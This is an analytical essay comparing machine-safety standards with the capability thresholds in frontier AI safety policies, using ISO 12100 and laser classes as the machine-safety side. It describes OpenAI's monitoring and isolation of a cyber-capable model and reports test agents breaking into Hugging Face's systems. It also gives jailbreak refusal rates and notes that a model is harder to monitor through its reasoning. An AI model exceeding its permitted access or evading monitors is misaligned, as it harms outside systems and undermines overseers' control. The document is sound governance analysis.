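# Energy and force limits in machine safety standards as a template for AI safeguards that scale with capability

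## How machine safety connects energy, harm and safeguards

Machine safety standards set out how manufacturers should keep machines from injuring the people who use them or stand near them. Many require more protection as a machine becomes able to deliver more energy to a person. A robot arm that works beside people without a fence has to keep its contact forces low, and a laser strong enough to blind someone needs enclosures and locks that a weak one can do without. The companies that build the most capable AI models have published similarly structured policies, which promise stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Whether machine standards are a good template for these policies depends on how the standards work, and much of their logic comes from a theory of how people get hurt.

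### Injury as a transfer of energy

Safety work once meant preventing accidents, mostly by trying to get people to be more careful. A different approach began with Hugh De Haven, an Allied pilot in the First World War who wondered why he had survived a serious crash when other men died in much milder ones. In 1942 he published an analysis of people who had survived falls of up to 150 feet. William Haddon, a physician who ran the US government's highway safety programme, drew the lesson in a paper of the late 1960s, *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, that even when nobody can prevent a crash, it may still be possible to prevent the injury. One of his examples was the steering column, which for seventy years had pointed at the driver's chest. Preliminary research suggested that new energy-absorbing columns were cutting drivers' injuries and deaths by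 70 to 80 per cent, though they do nothing to prevent crashes.

In 1961, the experimental psychologist J. J. Gibson gave a general definition of the agents of injury as the transfer of mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical energy. *Injuries are not accidents* (Bonilla-Escobar and Gutiérrez, 2014) credits him as the first to define them clearly. The word "agent" comes from medicine. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) describes mechanical energy as the agent in most injuries from vehicles, falls and weapons, in the same sense that a virus is the agent of polio. It acknowledges that poisoning and drowning fit less neatly, and treats them as parallel cases.

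Energy does harm when too much of it arrives or when it arrives too fast. Haddon (1973), in *Energy damage and the Ten Countermeasures Strategies*, describes energy moving "in such ways and amounts, and at such rapid rates" that it damages living or lifeless structures. Baker and Haddon cite the US Air Force physician John Stapp, who went from 632 miles per hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds while strapped into a harness. His average deceleration was about twenty times gravity, and he suffered no permanent injury. The same change of speed against a solid wall would have taken a few thousandths of a second and killed him.

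On this account there are a few basic ways to prevent an injury: have less energy, control how it escapes, keep it away from people, or make people better able to bear it. Haddon divided these into ten strategies. Jensen, in *Hierarchies of Hazard Control*, reprints the 1980 version, and most of the ten have an obvious use on a factory floor:

- Prevent the creation of the hazard. A workshop that buys its sheet metal ready cut needs no cutting blade.
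- Reduce the amount of it, for instance with a smaller motor or a lighter moving arm.
- Prevent its release, by locking the power switch in the "off" position while someone repairs the machine.
- Change the rate or place of its release. A valve can let a raised platform sink slowly when a hydraulic hose bursts.
- Separate it from people in space or time, by putting the controls out of arm's reach of the rollers.
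- Put a barrier in between, such as steel mesh around a drive belt.
- Change its basic qualities: round off a sharp edge.
- Make people more resistant. Jensen takes Haddon to have included helmets and gloves here.

The remaining two deal with the aftermath, from first aid to rehabilitation.

Haddon and Baker thought some of these measures more dependable than others. They preferred "passive" protection, which works without any effort from the person it protects, and they had evidence from safety belts to support this. In one American community, researchers showed some households a series of professionally made television messages about belts, and belt use did not rise. Buzzers and warning lights in 1972 cars had no substantial effect either, because most people found ways round them. When 1974 models refused to start until the front-seat occupants had fastened their belts, about half the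 drivers wore them, compared with a quarter in cars without the lock. Those were early figures from new cars only, but nearly half the drivers had still got past the lock.

### Hazard, risk and foreseeable misuse

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives machine designers their common vocabulary in ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010). ISO groups its machinery standards into three types. Type A standards hold general principles, type B standards cover one safety aspect or one kind of protective device, and type C standards cover one kind of machine. ISO 12100 is the only type A standard, according to *AI at work* (2021), a paper on technical standards for AI in workplaces. Where a type C standard differs from ISO 12100, the type C standard takes precedence. ISO 12100 is being revised, and public comment on the new draft ends on 14 September 2026, according to DIN's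 German listing, *Safety of machinery* (2026).

In the 2010 edition, *harm* is physical injury or damage to health, and a *hazard* is a potential source of harm. A spinning blade in a locked, empty room is a hazard, and a *hazardous situation* arises when a person is exposed to it. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), an identical national edition, breaks that probability down into people's exposure to the hazard, the likelihood of a dangerous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Designers have to consider both the most likely injury and the worst foreseeable one, even when the worst is improbable.

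According to the standard, many applications allow only a qualitative estimate of risk because data are lacking, and designers should not treat a clean accident record as proof of low risk. Machine safety has exact figures for some hazards, but its general method has to work without them.

Two of the terms need care when applied to AI. ISO uses *safeguard* only for a physical guard or a protective device such as a light curtain, and calls the wider family "protective measures". In discussions of AI, the word usually means any measure that reduces risk, such as a fence, a force limit, a model's refusal to answer or a lock on the servers. Comparing the two fields requires this wider meaning. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The standard's examples are children and people who lose concentration,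 react by reflex, take the easiest way to finish a job or feel pressure to keep the line running, none of whom are trying to hurt anyone.

### The three steps, on one machine

ISO 12100 puts protective measures in a fixed order. The designer first tries *inherently safe design*, which removes the hazard or reduces the risk by changing the machine itself. The designer then adds guards and protective devices for the risks that remain, and provides information for users last.

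In a small bench press that pushes steel pins into plastic housings, for example, a motor drives a ram downwards, and the hazard is that the ram could crush a finger. The operator loads a new housing every few seconds, so exposure is high. The designer can foresee that someone will reach in to straighten a crooked pin while the ram is moving.

The best remedy is a short stroke. If the gap under the ram is never wide enough to admit a finger, the ram cannot crush one, and no further protection is needed. If customers also want to press tall parts, the gap has to be wide, but the designer can slow the ram. Its kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so a 10-kilogram ram carries 0.8 joules at 0.4 metres per second and only 0.2 joules at half that speed. Slowing the ram reduces the impact, but the motor keeps pushing after contact and can still crush a finger. The designer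 would therefore have to limit the pushing force as well, and if seating the pin takes 2,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 200 kilograms, a force gentle enough for fingers will be too weak to seat it.

The remaining option is a guard, so the designer fits a clear door with an interlock, a switch that ties the door to the controls. The ram cannot move until the door is closed, and opening the door in mid-stroke stops it. Closing the door must not by itself restart the ram, since the door can swing shut while someone is still reaching in from the side. The door may also pinch, in which case the designer has to add pinching to the list of hazards and repeat the assessment. And it may add a second to the time each part takes, which gives the operator a reason to tape the switch down. ISO 12100 requires designers to take account of that incentive, and the obvious way to reduce it is to make the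 door quick to use.

Some risk remains because jams still happen, and clearing one means opening the back of the press. The manual therefore explains how to cut the power first, and a label on the panel repeats the warning. The standard does not allow the designer to rely on the manual instead of fitting a door where one is possible.

ISO uses this order because features built into the machine are likely to keep working, whereas even good guards can fail or be defeated, and users may not follow instructions. A short stroke still protects fingers after ten years of neglect, when the switch has worn and the label has peeled off. The seat-belt results are consistent with this reasoning.

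Jensen agrees with such rankings that eliminating the hazard comes first and measures that depend on human performance come last, but rejects the fine grading in between. Jensen ranks all the engineering measures in the middle equally, including weakening the hazard and fencing it off, and says designers should pick whatever combination suits the case. A slower ram would then not automatically be preferable to a good door. Jensen argues from a review of earlier lists and offers no injury data, so the dispute is hard to settle in general. It matters for AI because ISO's order would favour weakening a model's dangerous abilities over guarding them, while Jensen's would rank the two equally.

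### Class, limit and reliability

A standard that asks for more as the hazard grows has to specify what increases, and there are at least three possibilities.

One approach is to sort products into *classes* by how hazardous they are and attach a package of requirements to each class, as laser standards do. A standard could divide presses into light and heavy classes by the force of the ram, and require a door and a key switch on the heavy ones. Buyers and inspectors then know from the class what to expect, though two nearly identical presses may fall into different classes.

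A standard can also limit the force or energy that reaches a person, however powerful the machine is. Force limits for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, work this way. Under such a limit, a press could keep its powerful motor if it pushed hard only where no hand could be.

The standard can instead require a more reliable safeguard without limiting the energy. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes how standards for safety-related electronics do this. The designer rates the risk on several parameters, a table converts the ratings into a "safety integrity level", and a second table lists the measures required for that level. Machinery standards have a similar scale of performance levels, from a to e. One door switch may be enough for a press that can only bruise, but a press that can sever a hand may need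 two switches and a circuit that detects when they disagree.

Real machines often combine these approaches. A force limit that depends on a sensor is only as reliable as the sensor, so somebody still has to decide how often the sensor may fail. But the approaches place the burden differently, and each corresponds to one of the three proposals for AI examined later. Under the first, regulators or developers would sort models into classes by capability, with set duties for each class. The second would restrict what a model's outputs and actions can do to people, however capable the model is. For more severe possible harms, the third would require stronger evidence that the safeguards work.

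### How far published work compares AI with machines

A *capability threshold* is a described level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give a novice real help towards a biological weapon. A model that reaches the threshold may go ahead only with those safeguards in place. Promises of this kind are called "if-then commitments". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists them among the methods of managing AI risk and notes that several developers include them in their safety frameworks.

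Researchers have already applied parts of machine safety to AI, chiefly the order of preference. The closest comparison is in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which takes the three steps from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a parent document of ISO 12100. It arranges AI measures to match, from the training data through the model and the surrounding system to the wider ecosystem. The match is loose because a change to the surrounding system could be either a guard or a redesign. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety cases for AI (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use), also puts eliminating hazards ahead of reducing risk, but its point of reference is nuclear power. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also draws on nuclear safety, along with biosafety and aircraft control.

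Terms borrowed from machine safety do not always keep their meaning when applied to AI. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), inherently safe design means building models that people can interpret and leaving out inputs with no causal link to the outcome. This guards against wrong predictions rather than dangerous capabilities. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) comes closer to addressing dangerous capabilities because it deals with models that write software. It groups its remedies by how soon developers could apply them, and cautions that the ones available soonest do not reflect how severe the risks are. A scheme that scaled with the hazard would have to start from the severity of the risks.

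Other papers concern AI inside machines, where the standards apply directly. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) takes its definition of safety from ISO 12100 and uses it to check commands that a language model sends to a robot. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, has a table that presents integrity levels for industrial robots, force and pressure limits for collaborative robots, and safety cases for AI-driven robots as stages in the history of robotics. Matching a capability threshold to a laser class, a force limit or a performance level goes further than any of these uses of the standards, and the argument for it has to come from the standards and the developers' policies themselves.

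## How frontier AI policies tie safeguards to capability

A frontier AI policy is an AI developer's published rules for assessing its most capable models and protecting people from the severe harm they could cause. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first one in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model-testing organisation METR, lists twelve companies that have published one.

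### The if-then rule

The leading policies began as sets of if-then commitments. OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons has all the usual parts. It begins with a *threat model*, an account of how a model could lead to severe harm. Here, someone with only basic scientific training uses a model's help to make a known biological or chemical agent, then uses the agent in an attack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the *capability threshold* at the point where a model gives such a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI checks for this with *evaluations*, which test, for instance, whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory work or order materials over the internet. A model over the threshold needs *safeguards*, in this case protection against misuse and security controls. The *fallback* is that OpenAI does not release the model if the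 safeguards are not good enough.

A bench press endangers nobody until somebody switches it on, so its designer can finish the guard door first. An AI model, however, may be dangerous long before its release, because thieves could steal it or because it could break into other computers during training and testing. Policies therefore have to specify whether each safeguard must be ready for training, for use inside the company or for release to the public.

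Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms, not on machine standards. At level 1, staff can work on an open bench with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. At level 4, they wear pressurised suits or use sealed cabinets to handle agents such as Ebola virus. Like a laser class, a biosafety level brings a fixed package of precautions. But a laboratory chooses the level by judging how an organism spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists, rather than relying on a single measurement. Biosafety levels are also meant to keep the organism in the building, whereas a company that sells access to a model has to let people outside use it.

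*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other industries, such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The comparison with machine safety also comes from outside the policies, which have no obligation to follow it.

### Anthropic: from safety levels to Risk Reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Each AI Safety Level (ASL) was a set of such measures. The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models they would apply to. It first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and in the same month narrowed the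 level's security requirements so that they no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold has proved harder than writing the threshold. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a safety margin, much as an engineer rates a crane below the load that would break it. Tests were supposed to give warning well before a further sixfold scaling could carry a model over a threshold. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this margin, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. By February 2026 it had similar difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but found this increasingly hard to be sure of, and the judgement was more subjective than it liked. It had already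 promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that less would depend on this judgement.

Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. It said that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated (Anthropic, 2026). Biology was its main example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

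In these cases Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, which protected its own models. It had also hoped that governments and rival companies would act once a model crossed a threshold, but it could not make a strong case to them while it was unsure whether a threshold had been crossed. Governments had been slow to act. One company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards Anthropic foresaw for higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting models from theft, which found that the highest security standard was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

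Anthropic divided its policy into two lists rather than make ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to meet, which it wrote would have undermined the intention of the policy. One list now contains the measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever other companies do. The other, more demanding list matches capabilities to the safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt. Apart from some commitments that depend on competitors, Anthropic does not have to stop if the first list falls short of the second. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the change as a retreat from an earlier promise to pause training if a model became more capable than the company could control.

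Anthropic's policy now relies heavily on two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets nonbinding public goals, and Anthropic grades itself on them. One goal was to build an internal method of finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters that would do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed this in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target. A Risk Report, produced every three to six months, explains what the models can do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards are active and how much risk remains. It must also address any gaps between the company's measures and its recommendations for the industry. Outside experts review the reports in certain circumstances.

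A Risk Report resembles the information for users in ISO 12100, which ranks last among protective measures and may not replace a physical guard, such as a door, where one is possible. Anthropic argues that some AI safeguards are not possible, at least for one company acting alone. It kept the safeguards it already had, and the reports reveal more than the old policy did about how those safeguards fit the threats. But the if-then rule depended on its consequence, and publishing a gap in safeguards is a much weaker consequence than stopping.

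Anthropic has kept revising the policy. In Version 3.1, in April, it clarified that the threshold for AI research referred to a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity, and that the company could still pause development when the policy did not require it. In Version 3.3, in May, it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and keeps the same main parts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a further change to the AI research threshold among the recent amendments.

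Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July version of that threshold. Crossing it requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI be a plausible cause of the speed-up. Cotra, who works at METR, thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's investigators, who had seen extensive non-public data, were more guarded. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they accept that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but find it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold by then.

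On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier the company had published a safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerns one model and the statement to investors concerns the company's research as a whole. They show that this trigger has moved far from being a test that a given product passes or fails.

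Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which pairs proposals for legislation with voluntary steps by the company.

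### OpenAI: High and Critical

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The 2025 version tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers harm on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can measure it. Other worrying abilities, including a model's ability to undermine its safeguards, go on a research list without thresholds of their own. ISO 12100 is stricter on this point because it calls for a risk estimate even where data are lacking.

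Each tracked category has two thresholds, *High* and *Critical*. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. Critical capability opens a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

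A model can meet the framework's Critical threshold in two ways. A model equipped with tools qualifies if it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw unknown to the software's makers. A model also qualifies if someone can give it nothing more than a broad goal and it then works out a new way to attack well-defended systems and carries out the whole attack itself.

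The safeguards differ in timing as well as strength. A model with High cyber capability needs security controls during development, protection against misuse before release, and protection against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, and its rule for all three categories was to "halt further development" until it had specified a Critical standard.

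To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests with preset pass marks. It tries to bring out the model's full ability by testing a version that rarely refuses and giving it the best available supporting software. It treats the result as a lower bound on what attackers might achieve. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order a "deep dive" by human experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. The group also uses a separate report on the safeguards to judge whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

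*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says the framework explains more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together, but objects that it generally doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. It concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment. The framework has no equivalent of the performance levels in machinery standards.

OpenAI also departs from ISO 12100's order of preference. It notes in its change log that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability, so its framework relies mainly on guards, such as refusals, monitoring, vetted access and limits on the systems a model can reach. This is understandable, since capability is what OpenAI sells. But it means that safety depends almost entirely on the quality of the guards, as the bench press's safety depends on the quality of its door.

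OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only the company's own rules. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers legal duties and uses compute thresholds set by law.

### Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in May 2024, sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. At these levels, a model without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The levels cover misuse in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as the automation of AI research. In September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

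DeepMind tests for early signs of each level so that it can prepare before a model reaches it. It also recommends a standard of security against theft for each level. Before general release, DeepMind requires a safety case showing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must approve it. This resembles the reliability approach in machinery more closely than a fixed package does, because the developer chooses the safeguards and must then show that they are good enough.

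| Policy | Trigger | Safeguard | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to version 2.2 | Model reaches a capability threshold | Package for the matching AI Safety Level | Training and release |
| Anthropic, from version 3.0 | Regular assessment, with thresholds as one input | Anthropic's own planned measures; a stricter list recommended to the industry | Risk Report every three to six months |
| OpenAI, High | Model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm | Security controls and protection against misuse | Development (security) and release (misuse) |
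| OpenAI, Critical | Model opens a route to severe harm with no ready precedent | Unspecified in 2025 | Development onwards |
| Google DeepMind | Model reaches a Critical Capability Level | Security standard and safety case | Security once the level is reached; safety case before general release |

### Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI's Critical threshold was untested until the summer of 2026. The company released its first model with High cyber capability in February, and by August it was preparing a much stronger one, Astra. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), staff had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments.

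OpenAI thus acted on suspicion, as Anthropic had with biology. It moved Astra's testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection and encryption of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It also began using software to monitor everything Astra did as an agent, including during training, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI told the White House that it would delay the release. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's cyber abilities.

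The longest stoppages were in training, and the threshold was only part of the reason for them. Some weeks earlier, agents that OpenAI was testing on cyberattack tasks had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both the break-in and the suspicion about Astra as reasons for slowing down. By then, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A later post dates the two-week pause from the break-in, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that work had stopped because of it, so it is hard to know how much the framework would have slowed OpenAI without the break-in.

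OpenAI used the time to rebuild its research systems. It tightened the isolation of any task that ran code written by a model, and arranged its networks so that a single break-in would not open a path to the internet. The new monitoring begins with detectors that read a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This works like the door switch on a press, but it is slower and relies on people. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

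Four days later OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra got its own code to run far more often than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with much less computation. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

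Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer itself after the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine. OpenAI ran the tests with the access it planned for vetted defenders, so the scores measure what the model can do without its strictest safeguards.

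These results are impressive, but they do not by themselves show that the threshold was met. The threshold refers to many critical systems and to exploits of all severity levels, while OpenAI described attacks on one browser engine, one browser and one operating system. OpenAI concluded that the evidence as a whole was enough. Its framework allows that kind of judgement, and OpenAI erred on the side of more protection. Another company could have looked at the same results and stayed at High.

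The safeguards for release had to cover both criminals using Astra and Astra acting without permission. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because about one attempt in twelve still got past the refusals, OpenAI added separate filters, stricter limits for accounts that looked risky, and monitoring that could connect conversations. To limit unauthorised action, it relied first on training and then on monitors that could stop a task automatically. OpenAI warned that these monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

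OpenAI also restricted access to the most dangerous functions. A small group of testers got the advanced cybersecurity functions first, including, according to Fortune, the US government and companies in an existing programme for trusted users. A wider programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. The restriction also has a safety drawback, since defenders use the same skills to find and repair flaws. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the restriction would prevent some legitimate defensive work by agencies and businesses.

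OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation and just under four weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as better aligned and harder to misuse than GPT-5.6 Sol, but also harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

Whether OpenAI kept to its framework depends on how one reads the order to halt. The company never stopped all work on Astra. Some training and testing already met the new controls and continued while engineers brought the rest under them. In OpenAI's favour, Astra was only a suspected Critical model until 1 September, and by then the company had described its new requirements in public and judged them sufficient. But the 2025 text treats even models that OpenAI only forecasts to reach Critical as a severe danger, and it tied further development to a standard that OpenAI was still writing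 in August while it worked on Astra.

The framework had also said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model became Critical. On 18 August, when Astra was already suspected of being Critical, OpenAI had still only promised to "evolve" the document. At the end of September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should come before any further frontier reinforcement learning run, and that it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. On 18 November, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards for research, internal use and release. The post covers much of what the update was meant to cover, but OpenAI presented it as a post about its practices and did not title it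 a new version of the framework.

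## The case for classes: laser safety and capability levels

Sorting products into classes lets people agree on the safeguards for each class before they know which products will need them. Laser manufacturers were already using numbered classes in the early 1990s. The capability thresholds in frontier AI policies are an attempt to do something similar for models.

### Why developers set thresholds in advance

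METR published a primer on frontier AI policies in 2023, when the first ones appeared. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since defended thresholds in two reports. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives lead time as one reason for them, since safeguards against biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks can take a long time and a lot of money to build. A company that starts building them only once it has a dangerous model must either hold the model back or release it with too little protection.

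Thresholds also make it harder for a company to choose safety measures by convenience. The Forum warns that without them, these decisions may become ad hoc. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable, but staff and outsiders can hold it to a rule written a year earlier.

Companies can also make the opposite mistake and put expensive safeguards on weak models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) points out that an if-then rule avoids this, because the safeguards are required only when the capability appears.

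A threshold can be based on computing power, risk or capability. Computing power is the easiest to measure, but efficient methods can produce a dangerous model with less of it, and a large model may be harmless. The Forum therefore recommends it only as a first filter. People ultimately care about risk itself, such as the probability of a given number of deaths. Aviation regulators set risk limits per flight hour using data on past failures, but AI has no comparable record. Capability is a better guide to danger than computing power and is easier to test than risk. The Forum calls it an effective compromise, and most developers have chosen it.

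### From a safe exposure to a class limit

Laser safety needs no such compromise, because the hazard is light, which a meter can measure. BSI's *Safety of laser products* (2014), the British edition of the international standard IEC 60825-1, bases its method on the eye. The eye can focus a laser beam that fills a fully open pupil, about 7 millimetres wide, onto a spot 10 to 20 thousandths of a millimetre across. The light is then about 200,000 times as intense at the retina as at the pupil, so a few thousandths of a watt can matter.

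The *maximum permissible exposure* is the level of laser light that people can normally receive without harm. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection derives these levels from experiments and sets them below known hazard levels. They vary with the colour of the light and the length of the exposure. For visible light, the limit for exposures of up to ten seconds, except very short pulses, is 18 × t^0.75 joules per square metre, where t is the exposure time in seconds. The permitted energy grows more slowly than the exposure time, so longer exposures require a weaker beam.

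An *accessible emission limit* turns this into a limit on the product. It is the most laser radiation that a product of a given class may let a person receive. Class 2, for example, covers visible lasers that are safe for an accidental glance. The standard puts the glance at a quarter of a second, and the limit follows from some short arithmetic:

- Permitted energy: 18 × 0.25^0.75 ≈ 6.36 joules per square metre.
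- Permitted power: 6.36 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 25.5 watts per square metre.
- Area of a 7-millimetre pupil: π × 0.0035² ≈ 0.0000385 square metres.
- Power through the pupil: 25.5 × 0.0000385 ≈ 0.00098 watts, or about 1 milliwatt.

Class 1 lasers have to be safe for longer exposures. The standard assumes 100 seconds for a visible beam that nobody looks into on purpose. By then, the exposure limit for green, yellow or red light has levelled off at 10 watts per square metre, and the same pupil admits about 0.39 milliwatts at that level. Class 3R allows five times the Class 2 limit. Schulmeister notes in *The new edition of the international laser product safety standard IEC 60825-1* (2017) that the half-watt limit of Class 3B does not come directly from the exposure limits.

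The manufacturer then has to measure the beam as a person might encounter it. One test uses a detector opening of 7 millimetres, the width of the pupil, 10 centimetres from the source. Another uses a 50-millimetre opening at two metres, to represent someone looking through binoculars. A wide beam that is safe for the naked eye but not through binoculars gets the letter M, as in Class 1M. The tests use whichever settings give the strongest beam, and if a user can remove a filter without tools, the manufacturer has to test without it. A warning in the manual not to remove the filter makes no difference, because the class "cannot be based on appropriate behaviour of the user".

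A laser product must also stay within the limits of its class when something breaks. Manufacturers consider each single fault that they can reasonably foresee, such as a surge of current that makes a laser diode shine more brightly. They may disregard a fault if the product automatically dims the beam before anyone is likely to be exposed to it, but not if a person has to switch the laser off. They must also allow for measurement errors and ageing.

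Laser classes have a fixed reference point in the human eye, but AI developers disagree about what to measure their models against. In mid-2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic compared its models' abilities with what was possible in 2023, while Meta asked whether a model made something possible that existing tools, including rival models, did not. Applied to lasers, Meta's approach would make a 10-milliwatt pointer acceptable once 9-milliwatt pointers were widely sold. The Forum warns that comparisons like Meta's can lead to "risk creep", in which each model adds only a little danger to what is already available and the total keeps rising.

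### What each class requires

Lasermet, a laser safety company, describes Class 1 simply as safe and Class 3R as "Not safe. Low risk." The main classes compare as follows for a continuous visible beam:

| Class | Upper limit | Hazard | Controls and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 mW (less for blue light) | Safe, though it can dazzle | Class label |
| 2 | 1 mW | Safe for an accidental glance | Label warning people not to stare |
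| 3R | 5 mW | Low risk of eye injury | Warning labels, including one at the beam's exit |
| 3B | 500 mW | Direct beam hazardous to eyes; reflections from matt surfaces normally safe | Labels as for 3R, key switch, beam stop, remote interlock connector, emission warning |
| 4 | None | Direct beam hazardous to eyes and skin; scattered light may be too; fire risk | As for 3B, plus manual reset |

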